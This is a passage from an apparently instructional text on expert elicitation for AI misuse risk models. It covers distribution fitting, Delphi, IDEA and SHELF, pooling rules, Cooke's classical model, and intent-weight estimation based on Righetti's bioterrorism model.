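The organiser should keep the exact wording of each question, both rounds of estimates with their reasons, the original and rescaled ranges, and a list of who dropped out. They also have to choose whether to count dropouts' first-round answers, and a reviewer can check that choice only if the organiser has kept both rounds. Hemming and colleagues got slightly worse results when their final averages included the first-round answers of the 18 people who had dropped out.

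### From a range to a distribution

A simulation draws values from a probability distribution, but the four answers do not fully specify one. The best guess could be a mean, a median or a mode (the most likely value), and nobody asks the expert how the remaining probability divides between values below and above the range. Hemming and colleagues warn that nobody had yet done the testing needed for a standard way of fitting distributions to IDEA answers.

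For a share or a probability, a natural choice is the beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1. Its density at x is proportional to x^(α − 1) × (1 − x)^(β − 1). The two numbers α and β set its shape, and its mean is α ÷ (α + β). A PERT distribution is a beta distribution stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b, with its mode at m:

α = 1 + 4(m − a) ÷ (b − a)

β = 1 + 4(b − m) ÷ (b − a)

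The mean of a PERT distribution is (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6, where a and b are the lower and upper limits and m is the best guess, so the best guess counts four times as much as either limit. A lognormal distribution, which allows any positive value, usually suits an uplift factor or a number of attempts better because neither has a fixed upper limit.

An expert gives a best guess of 0.30 and a range of 0.20 to 0.50 with 60% confidence. The table shows three distributions that an analyst could defend as a reading of those answers.

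| Distribution | How it uses the answers | Mean | Chance of 0.20 to 0.50 | Chance above 0.60 | Chance above 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, α = 2.5, β = 4.5 | Fits the original range, with the mode at 0.30 | 0.36 | 59% | 9% | 3% |
| Beta, α = 4, β = 7 | Fits the rescaled range of 0.15 to 0.60 | 0.36 | 71% | 5% | 1% |
| PERT, 0.15 to 0.60 | Treats the rescaled range as absolute limits | 0.33 | 93% | 0% | 0% |

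The means are close, so the choice of distribution hardly affects the expected harm if everything else in the model stays the same, but the upper tails are very different. The expert left a 40% chance that the value lies outside 0.20 to 0.50, and the PERT distribution reduces this to 7%. This happens because of a common mistake: entering a 90% range where PERT requires the minimum and maximum. An analyst who wants to use PERT should ask for absolute limits, or widen the limits until about 5% of the probability lies beyond each end of the 90% range.

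Hemming and colleagues found that fitting a beta, PERT or lognormal distribution instead of rescaling linearly made little difference to their charts or discussion. This supports linear rescaling for feedback between rounds, but not for a model meant to estimate the chance of an extreme loss. Experts already tend to understate the tails. *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* describes people's estimates of extreme values as biased towards the centre. A simple safeguard is to tell the expert what the fitted tail implies and ask whether they agree: "This curve gives a 9% chance that more than 60 in 100 attempts succeed. Is that what you believe?"

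### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

In a classic Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds without talking to one another. Between rounds, they see a summary of the group's answers and reasons. In IDEA, experts discuss their first estimates before giving second ones, which the organiser combines with a formula. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) relies more on the group. As *Had enough of experts?* (2024) describes it, the experts first receive an introduction to probability, and a facilitator then guides their discussion. They may express their beliefs by placing chips in bins to build a histogram, or by giving quartiles, the values that divide the probability into four equal parts. The group then settles on one distribution.

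SHELF avoids much of the guesswork in fitting a curve, because the experts can see the distribution and object if its tail looks wrong. But a single agreed curve can hide a disagreement that the model's users ought to know about, and a confident expert may have more influence than the evidence justifies. Delphi gives such a person less opportunity to sway the group. *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* (2015), a review, describes reduced social pressure as a major strength of the method. However, if experts cannot question one another, misunderstandings may go uncorrected.

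Costs depend more on the number of questions and the travel than on the name of the method.

| Method | Contact between experts | Result | Example of the time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic Delphi | Written feedback, no conversation | Revised individual answers | Three rounds over three months |
| IDEA | Written feedback and a discussion | Individual answers combined by formula | Five weeks by email for the reef trial |
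| SHELF | Discussion with a facilitator | One distribution agreed by the group | One day for three experts and five parameters |

The Delphi example is the 272-expert study of AI risks discussed below. For IDEA, Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months for preparation and advise asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. They estimate that a two-day workshop could replace the five weeks of emails. Working remotely saves travel. However, *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of clinical trials, warns that experts who answer remotely may misread the question or the evidence, which can make their answers differ widely. Some organisers also use seed questions to give more weight to experts who score better on them, which adds to everyone's work.

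The SHELF example comes from *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), which covers a planned trial in motor neurone disease. Three specialists estimated five parameters and answered ten seed questions. Two of them had helped write the trial's grant application. The trial had not yet measured the parameters, so agreement among the specialists could not show that their estimates were right.

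The evidence suggests that IDEA is more accurate than classic Delphi, but much of it comes from IDEA's developers. Hemming and colleagues cite work by Hanea and colleagues (2016) in which adding one discussion to a standard Delphi process made answers more accurate. For a few narrow coefficients, IDEA with about ten people is a sensible default. SHELF may be worth the effort when one or two parameters dominate the result and the shape of the tail matters. Delphi suits a large panel that has to compare many risks.

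### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study between September and November 2025, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions. They rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's answers and one another's anonymized comments.

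For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or the global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations made cost-effective efforts to reduce them. They also used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable 7 types of actor and 14 economic sectors were, and how responsible each type of actor was for addressing the risk.

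Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five risks and was at least 5% for all 24. The panel considered AI users and the public most vulnerable, and assigned most responsibility to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI.

| Risk | Experts rating it | Catastrophic harm, business as usual | Catastrophic harm, pragmatic mitigations |
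|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are averages of opinions. The summary on MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* has a headline stating that 18 risk domains "carry" a probability of at least 10%, which makes the estimates sound like measurements. Saeri and colleagues more carefully describe the numbers as a summary of expert belief. They also note that their participants were AI risk specialists without a record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, covers only how much the estimate would vary between samples of similar experts. A larger panel would narrow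 the interval but would not correct any error the experts share.

In the table, the probability for weapons and cyberattacks falls from 21% to 12%, a relative reduction of 0.43. This figure is hard to use as a mitigation effectiveness because Saeri and colleagues did not ask about any particular safeguard, and they acknowledge that their short description of pragmatic mitigations let each expert imagine a different set of policies. It also applies to the probability of the worst level of harm, whereas a model may need the reduction in successful attacks or in average losses.

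An analyst cannot take an intent weight or an uplift factor from the study either. Its category of weapons and cyberattacks ranges from lone actors to state weapons programmes, and the experts gave no separate estimates of the number of attackers, their chance of success or the difference that AI makes. The business-as-usual scenario includes AI, so it cannot serve as the baseline for measuring that difference. The 24 probabilities cannot be added up, because the categories overlap and one catastrophe could count under several of them. The severity levels are also hard to convert into a model's units. Setting a million deaths equal to $100 billion would value a life at $100,000, and Saeri and colleagues accept that their examples of each level may not be equivalent.

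A broad panel is more useful before and after the detailed modelling. Its ranking can help an analyst decide which risks to model first, and its written reasons may include a route to harm that the model leaves out. If a detailed model puts the five-year chance of a catastrophic cyberattack at 0.1%, against the panel's 21%, the model could still be right, but the analyst should find out whether the panel used a broader definition, considered a route that the model omits, or was more pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study of how effective possible mitigations are. Such a study could supply a coefficient if each question named the safeguard, the attackers and the quantity the safeguard is meant to reduce.

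## Combining experts who disagree

An IDEA study ends with several sets of private estimates, which the organiser has to combine with a formula. The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of experts. Suppose one expert puts an attack's chance of success at 0.001 and another puts it at 0.1. The arithmetic mean is about 0.05, but the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of about 0.01. With the rest of the model unchanged, the choice between them changes the expected harm nearly fivefold.

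### Pooling rules

Linear pooling takes the arithmetic mean of n probabilities, and logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of their odds:

Linear: P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

Logarithmic: pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where o = p ÷ (1 − p)

Both formulas can also give some experts more weight than others.

Linear pooling suits an analyst who thinks one of the experts is right but cannot tell which. If one expert expects 1,000 attempts to produce 1 success on average and another expects 100, an analyst who considers the experts equally likely to be right should expect about 50. The drawback is that the highest estimate dominates the result.

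Logarithmic pooling makes more sense when the experts have seen the same evidence and differ mainly through random errors of scale, because someone who is ten times too high then offsets someone who is ten times too low. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) mentions another argument for it, that it is "externally Bayesian", meaning that updating on new evidence gives the same answer before or after pooling. Suppose two equally weighted experts give probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001, and new evidence multiplies the odds by 5. Logarithmic pooling gives 0.05 in either order, while linear pooling gives 0.18 if the experts update first and 0.21 if the analyst pools first. However, logarithmic pooling is sensitive to very low estimates, and a single estimate of zero makes the pooled probability zero regardless of the others.

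The median uses only the middle estimate, or the mean of the middle two. Typing errors and wild guesses have little effect on it, but neither does an outlying estimate from an expert who knows something the others do not. The table shows how the results of the three rules change when one member of an invented five-person panel changes an estimate.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
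|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001, 0.002, 0.005, 0.02, 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Highest estimate raised to 0.5 | 0.106 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Lowest estimate cut to 1 in a million | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

All three rules give a result between the lowest and highest estimates, which is wrong if the experts have separate evidence that supports the same conclusion. Suppose everyone starts from a 1% chance, and two experts each raise it to 10% because of independent discoveries. Someone who knew about both discoveries would put the chance at 55%. This is a good reason to have the experts share their evidence before the analyst pools their estimates.

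When experts give whole distributions, linear pooling averages the probability they assign to each value. Logarithmic pooling multiplies their densities and rescales the result, which concentrates the probability where they agree. Quantile averaging separately averages their 5% points, their medians and their 95% points. It is easy to compute, and many analysts do it without realising that they have chosen a pooling rule.

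Averaging experts' quantiles can produce a range that all of them consider very unlikely. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. The averaged range is 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. The same thing can happen to an intent weight on a logarithmic scale. If one expert's range is 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 and another's is 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, averaging the logarithms gives 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, which is the gap between the two ranges.

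Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013) argued for quantile averaging, which produces narrower distributions than linear pooling. This helps when the linear pool is too wide, but in practice the narrower distributions have often been overconfident. Colson and Cooke report that, across 33 expert studies, a statistical test rejected the quantile-averaged distributions as inaccurate in 18 at the 5% level, and in 9 of those at the 0.1% level.

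The combination rule matters even when an analyst wants only a single number. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their linearly pooled distribution was close to 200. Across 570 such predictions, Cooke and colleagues found that the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from pooling the distributions first.

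For a model of expected harm, linear pooling is the better default because it keeps the possibility that the most worried expert is right. An analyst whose experts differ by more than a factor of ten should also report the result of logarithmic pooling, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the pooling rule.

### Multiplying before averaging

When a model multiplies several coefficients, the result also depends on whether the experts' estimates are averaged before or after multiplying. Suppose one expert gives 0.1 for an attacker's chance of entering a network and 0.9 for the chance of then stealing data, while another gives 0.9 and 0.1. Both experts put the chance of the whole attack succeeding at 0.09, so multiplying first and then averaging gives 0.09. Averaging first gives 0.5 for each step and 0.25 for the attack, almost three times either expert's figure.

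The difference is the covariance between the experts' answers:

Mean of the products = product of the means + covariance

Here the covariance is −0.16, because the expert who is high on one step is low on the other. The error can also go the other way. If one expert gives 0.1 for both steps and the other gives 0.9 for both, the mean of their products is 0.41, but averaging first still gives 0.25. An analyst who averages each coefficient separately therefore understates the risk when some experts are pessimistic about everything. Logarithmic pooling does not solve the problem. In the original example, the geometric mean of the odds still gives 0.5 for each step and 0.25 for the attack.

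A simulation can make the same mistake less visibly. If it draws the estimate for each step from a randomly chosen expert, a quarter of its runs will combine the two estimates of 0.9 and give the attack an 81% chance of success, which neither expert believes. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, avoid this by drawing every coefficient in a run from the same expert, with each expert equally likely. In the example, every run would then give the attack a 9% chance of success. The result is a linear pool of the experts' total risks, and if an expert's view of the attack led them to pair a low number with a high one, the two stay together.

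Drawing from one expert at a time requires every expert to answer every question. If a specialist in network intrusion skips the questions about stealing data, the analyst has to use someone else's answers for those steps, and the link between the numbers is lost. The method also leaves open whether the uncertainties within one expert's answers are related.

### Cooke's classical model

So far every expert has had equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known alternative, the classical model, which weights experts by their performance on seed questions, questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each one, experts give a 5% quantile, a median and a 95% quantile. These three values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

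The calibration score measures how well an expert's results fit those percentages. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, defines it as follows. Let p be the expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), s the shares of true values that actually fall in each bin, and N the number of seed questions. Then:

D = s₁ ln(s₁ ÷ p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂ ÷ p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃ ÷ p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄ ÷ p₄)

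Calibration score = probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least 2 × N × D

An empty bin adds zero to D. A score near 0 means that a well-calibrated expert would rarely get results this bad by chance.

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions, all in percentages. To keep the arithmetic short, expert A gives 20%, 50% and 80% for every question, and expert B gives 45%, 50% and 55%. The true values are 12, 30, 38, 46, 48, 52, 54, 63, 71 and 88. A's four bins contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values, so D is 0.044, 2ND is 0.89 and the score is 0.83. B's bins contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, so D is 0.75, 2ND is 15.0 and the score is about 0.002. Six of the ten true values lie outside B's 90% ranges. If each range had a 90% chance of containing the true value, six or more misses would happen about once in 7,000 such tests.

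An expert could earn a good calibration score with very wide ranges, so the model also scores information. This score compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over a background range. If r is the share of the background range that each bin covers, then for one question:

Information score = p₁ ln(p₁ ÷ r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂ ÷ r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃ ÷ r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄ ÷ r₄)

The analyst averages each expert's information score over the questions. The background range normally extends 10% beyond all the experts' quantiles and the true value, but for percentages the analyst can set it to run from 0 to 100. When answers span orders of magnitude, the analyst can use a logarithmic background. Expert A's bins cover 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of the range, giving an information score of 0.23. Expert B's bins cover 45%, 5%, 5% and 45%, giving a score of 1.76.

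Each expert whose calibration score reaches a cut-off gets a weight proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. The other experts get zero weight. The pooled distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions, known as a linear pool.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 |
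| Information score | 0.23 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| Weight without a cut-off | 98% | 2% |
| Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 | 100% | 0% |

B is almost eight times as informative as A but has hardly any influence. This is by design. Calibration scores often differ by several orders of magnitude, while information scores vary much less, so information mainly separates experts with similar calibration.

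The analyst can fix the cut-off at 0.05, but usually tries different values and keeps the one that gives the pooled distribution the highest product of calibration and information on the seed questions. This can leave very few experts with any weight. Colson and Cooke found that in 12 of 33 studies, the version with separate weights for each question matched the best single expert. Cooke does not regard the other experts as rejected, because he thinks their input is already present in the smaller group. A client who paid for a panel of ten may still want to know if the result came from only one of them.

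Small differences between scores mean little. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, note that the highest possible score with ten seed questions is 0.83, because a perfect score would require half a true value in some bins. They compare an expert who scores 0.83 with another whose answers are identical except for four medians, which exactly equal the true values. The second expert is more accurate but scores only 0.39, because a true value equal to the median is counted in the bin below it. The chi-square approximation is also poor with ten questions. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good and not ranking experts within that group.

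### Performance weights against equal weights

Performance weights will naturally look good on the seed questions used to compute them, and in all but one of the 33 studies they beat equal weights on those questions. The analyst needs to know whether they also work on new questions. Clemen (2008) raised this issue in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, and Cooke (2008) agreed in his reply that it was the most important one in the comment. The true answers to a study's main questions rarely become available, so researchers usually set aside some seed questions, compute the weights from the rest, and test the pooled distribution on the questions set aside.

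Early tests of performance weights gave mixed results. Clemen left out one seed question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weights did better in 9. A result at least that good would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant one when they extended the work to 40.

Cooke objects that testing performance weights by leaving out one question is biased against them. In his example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both experts deserve the same weight, and the pooled chance of tails is 50%. Removing one tail makes the first expert look four times as credible as the second, which lowers the pooled chance of tails to 32%, and this forecast is then tested on the tail that was removed. Removing a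 head causes the opposite error. The objection is sound, but the example also shows that a single question can change the weights a lot, which is a problem for anyone with only a few seed questions.

Later researchers set aside larger groups of questions. The table shows how many studies found that performance weights had the higher product of calibration and information on those questions.

| Analysis | Test | Performance weights ahead |
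|---|---|---|
| Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) | All possible splits of the seeds | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke | Weights from 80% of the seeds | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues | Weights from 80% of the seeds | 42 of 49 studies |

The last two rows overlap, because Cooke and colleagues added newer studies to the earlier 33. If the methods were equally good, the probability of 26 or more wins out of 33 would be 0.001. Colson and Cooke also combined their results for all splits with those from 40 of the older studies, leaving out duplicates, and found performance weights ahead in 54 of the 73 studies.

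The advantage of performance weights shrinks on new questions. In the 33 studies, they scored 3.36 times as high as equal weights on the questions used to set them, but only 1.44 times as high on new ones. They score higher because they are more informative, but their calibration is slightly worse. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on new questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A risk modeller who cares most about not understating the tails could reasonably prefer equal weights.

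Cooke helped write most of this work, and the main score is the one his method tries to maximise, but the results hold up fairly well on a different measure. Eggstaff and colleagues repeatedly split the same 62 studies to produce 75 million test predictions, which are therefore far from independent. The performance-weighted median was closer to the true value in 74% of them. In the 49 newer studies, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.65 times the error from performance weights, so performance weights reduced the error by about 39%, not the 65% that Cooke and colleagues report.

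They also tested whether the differences between experts are just noise by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If nobody is consistently better than anyone else, shuffling should make no difference. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions, when chance alone would produce two or three such studies. They estimate that the differences could be noise in about a fifth of panels. This is good evidence that some people are consistently better at stating their uncertainty on one set of questions, but they did not test whether the skill carries over to a different kind of question.

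### Too few seeds, or the wrong ones

Critics worry that a handful of questions cannot identify the best experts. Cooke and colleagues themselves give an example from a 2018 study of ice sheets, which had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. They computed the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight received no weight from some sets and all of it from others. They conclude that the tests support the method in general but cannot confirm the weights in a particular study.

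Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane argue for at least 15 when there are no more than 35 main questions and the workshop lasts at least a day, though they base this on experience, not an experiment. Colson and Cooke found no correlation between the number of seeds in a study and the advantage of performance weights on new questions, but their studies had only 7 to 17 seeds, too narrow a range to rule one out. A practical check, which Cooke does routinely, is to repeat the calculation leaving out each seed and each expert in turn. Colson and Cooke suggest that equal weights may be the better choice if performance weights beat them on the seeds used to calculate the weights but not on seeds that were held out.

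Making the seed questions relevant is the harder problem for AI risk. The method assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will do well on the main ones, but Hanea and Nane doubt that performance transfers between different kinds of task. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on one another. They recommend asking the seed questions in exactly the same format as the main questions. This affects risk modellers because the standard method handles continuous quantities, not the probability of a single event. The organiser can ask for a frequency instead, as in IDEA.

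### Seed questions for intent and safeguards

The best seed questions are on the same subject as the main questions and have answers that will become known shortly after the elicitation. According to Hanea and Nane, unpublished past data on the same subject or future data on a neighbouring subject are reasonable substitutes, and past data on a neighbouring subject are a last resort. The invented questions below show how this could apply to AI risk.

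| Source of the answer | Safeguards | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject, future | How many of 200 bypass attempts will succeed in next month's test? | How many new ransomware groups will a named tracker list next quarter? |
| Same subject, past but unpublished | How many of last month's 200 test attempts succeeded? | How many accounts did a developer ban last quarter for attempted cyber attacks? |
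| Neighbouring subject, future | How many of 1,000 test phishing emails will a company's filter miss next month? | How many people will a named country's courts convict of fraud next quarter? |

Cooke and colleagues advise analysts to start by describing the experiment that would answer the main question if it were practical. For a safeguard, that experiment would randomly assign attackers to a protected or an unprotected system and count the successes. Nobody can run this with real criminals, but a developer can run it with hired testers and keep the results sealed until the panel has answered. Seed questions based on these results are close to the coefficient, although testers may be more persistent or less skilled than real attackers.

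The ideal experiment for setting an intent weight would follow a large group of capable people and count those who attempt harm. The available records cover only people who acted and were noticed. An expert could know crime statistics well and still have no idea how many capable people would act if AI made an attack easier. Seed questions about intent are therefore better for finding overconfident experts than for deciding whose estimate to trust.

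The method has nevertheless been applied to subjects close to these. Cooke's 2016 list of studies includes a panel on terrorism and one on how people respond to different doses of biological agents. The terrorism panel had seven experts and ten seeds. Colson and Cooke report that its top-scoring expert had a calibration score of only 0.02, compared with 0.06 for equal weights and 0.39 for performance weights. When 80% of the seeds were used to set the weights, performance weights scored 1.33 times as high as equal weights on the remaining seeds. When 40% or fewer were used, performance weights did worse than equal weights.

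Writing good seed questions takes time and specialist knowledge. Hanea and Nane recommend consulting one or two specialists, who then cannot join the panel, and making sure the briefing documents do not contain the answers. The questions should also require judgement, because a test of remembered facts shows little about how people handle uncertainty. The effort may be worthwhile for a panel on safeguards with 15 sealed test results, but equal weights are easier to defend for intent.

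### When to show the disagreement

Analysts should take some disagreements back to the experts before pooling their estimates. In SaferAI's ransomware study, one of the nine experts was shown a baseline and gave an estimate with AI that was a third of it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Each answer could be the expert's real opinion or a mistake, and only that expert can say which.

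Pooling also hides important disagreement when the panel splits into camps. Suppose four experts put a safeguard's effectiveness near 0.1 because they think attackers will easily get round it, while four others put it near 0.9 because they think attackers will fail. The mean of 0.5 describes a mediocre safeguard that nobody on the panel expects. The analyst should show both groups' results and state the factual question that divides them, since a test of the safeguard might settle it.

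Outliers also deserve a closer look, because their own uncertainty is an unreliable guide to whether they are wrong. Murray and colleagues measured whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's mean. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, so some showed little tendency to be less confident when they were far from the group.

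Experts disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the AI capabilities in the question became more advanced. The mean of the total risk also lay above the middle half of the simulated results, so a minority of high values strongly influenced it. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing detailed numbers lets other experts find exactly where they disagree. Drawing from one expert at a time makes this easy, because the analyst can report each expert's total risk next to the pooled one.

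The separate results matter most when the choice of pooling rule decides the outcome. Suppose a developer's limit for the chance of success is 0.02. The combined estimate from the two experts who gave 0.001 and 0.1 is above that limit under linear pooling and below it under logarithmic pooling. The analyst should choose the rule before seeing the answers, so that nobody can pick the one that gives the result they want, and should still tell the developer that the other rule would reverse the decision.

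## Estimating how many capable people would attempt harm

Pooling rules can only combine what experts know, and experts know very little about the intent weight. For catastrophic attacks, the weight is so close to zero that most people can't judge its size intuitively. One person in a million and one in a billion both sound like "almost nobody", but choosing one over the other changes the risk estimate by a factor of 1,000.

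### Few cases, many of them hidden

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for the research non-profit GovAI, Righetti (2025) tried to quantify intent. He considered "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five people, who might deliberately cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. Because nobody has ever done this, he looked for people with science degrees who had pursued other weapons and might have chosen to cause such an epidemic if they could. He treated the record as two such cases in 30 years.

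Two cases are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. If such attempts occur at random, seeing two in 30 years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average of anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2 per 30 years. That is a 30-fold range even if the count is complete.

Public records probably miss many attempts, because police may keep a foiled plot quiet and people who give up early leave no record. Righetti gives the example of ricin, a plant poison. The United States has had about eight public ricin incidents this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists he spoke to felt strongly that the true figure was above ten a year. Terrorism also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, so an average over several decades may not match the rate in any particular year.

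Potential attackers are also less likely to start if they expect a year of work and a 1% chance of success than if they expect three months of work and a 20% chance.

### The dispute over attack probabilities

The US Department of Homeland Security faced this problem in its 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment. Experts estimated the probabilities of terrorists' choices, and the department combined them in an event tree, much as nuclear engineers had done for equipment failures. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the assessment in 2008 and objected that terrorists, unlike equipment, observe defences and choose accordingly. The committee advised the department to correct the assessment's faults before basing decisions on it, and to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries.

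Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the probabilistic approach in 2010. They accepted that intelligence agencies' information on terrorists is limited and uncertain, but argued that it is still among the best available. They saw the task as turning it into usable inputs and combining it with other models of how terrorists behave.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, made the more basic objection that terrorists can research their options before deciding, so they may act on probabilities that differ from the defender's. A defender who relies on one set of estimates is not protected against that difference. Ezell replied that Brown and Cox had "repackaged" limitations he and his colleagues had already identified, and that analysts could take the terrorists' knowledge into account. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and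 More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that he had refuted none of their technical points, and that asking analysts to allow for what an attacker knows may be "worse than useless" if the analysts do not know it themselves.

In an invented example, an attacker can choose between two sites. An attempt succeeds 80% of the time at the unguarded site and 10% of the time at the guarded one. The analyst can't tell which is which, so she gives each site a 50% chance of being the target and a 45% chance that an attack on it would succeed. She multiplies the two numbers for each site and adds the results, which gives an overall chance of success of 45%. But an attacker who scouts both sites will pick the unguarded one and succeed 80% of the time, so her total is far too low even though each of her numbers was reasonable.

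Ezell's answer works here if the analyst expects the attacker to scout. She should estimate the probability of success at a site *given that the attacker chose it*, which is 80%. If she thinks the attacker is only 50% likely to scout, she can average the probabilities with and without scouting, which gives 62.5%. Brown and Cox are right that she can't work out the attacker's probabilities without knowing what he knows, but she can still make an estimate that allows for her ignorance.

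Their objection is stronger when somebody acts on the estimate. Suppose analysts put a 70% chance on an attack at site A, and the department guards A and leaves B alone. Attackers who notice will go to B, and the 70% estimate will no longer hold. To judge how much a new defence would help, analysts have to estimate the probability again with that defence in place.

This criticism applies less to a baseline intent weight covering millions of unconnected people than to a forecast of one group's target, because no single opponent is trying to outwit the analyst. However, the baseline may not hold once AI is more capable, since people who learn that an attack has become easier may be more willing to try it. The intent weight therefore needs one estimate without the AI system and another with it.

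### Six parameters and three groups

Righetti makes both estimates. His model multiplies six parameters:

Expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people with the relevant education and enough money.
- L is the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory.
- O is the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside it, including the police.
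- R is the intent weight, which he calls the radicalization rate: the share who would put at least a month of effort into such an attack in a given year.
- E is the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people.
- D is the number of deaths if it does.

He estimates A, L, O and R separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else with enough money.

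The one-month threshold for R is low. Righetti estimates that only 32% of the people who pass it would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. He accounts for these dropouts in L, because people who give up early rarely succeed. An analyst who took R from a record of year-long plots but kept Righetti's L would count the dropouts twice.

The baseline is easy to reproduce after correcting a mislabelled row. Righetti's summary tables define O as the percentage who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", with 67% for PhDs and either 33% or 26% for the other groups. His detailed table gives nearly the same numbers, 65%, 26% and 26%, as success rates. The detailed table must be right, since he argues that PhDs would find these obstacles easier to overcome.

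| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L, laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| O, operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| A × L × O, people able to succeed | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| R, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Expected releases per year | 0.00585 | 0.00156 | 0.00026 |

The releases add up to 0.00767 a year. Multiplying by E (20%) gives 0.00153, or 0.15% a year, which matches the published figure. The number of capable people comes to 97,500, close to the published 89,000.

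Taking the "caught or stopped" label literally would give about 230,000 capable people, and STEM graduates would replace PhDs as the largest source of risk. Readers could not detect the mistake from the final probability, which would still be 0.17%.

The deaths match less closely, since with D at 2.5 million the product is about 3,800 deaths a year, nearly twice the published 2,000. Righetti calls the published figure "expected deaths", but it appears to be the median of his simulation, which is lower than the mean when a few outcomes are extremely bad.

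### Where the intent weights came from

Righetti used several kinds of evidence, and none of it measures the quantity directly.

| Evidence | Attempts per million people a year | How he treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 0.01 | Estimate for STEM graduates |
| Plots to assassinate US presidents | 0.1 | Estimate from comparable violence |
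| Extremist beliefs, and how often people act on them | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Lower bound |
| Survey answers about STEM graduates | 0.01 to 100 | Upper bound |
| Survey answers about PhDs | 1 to 100 | Upper bound |

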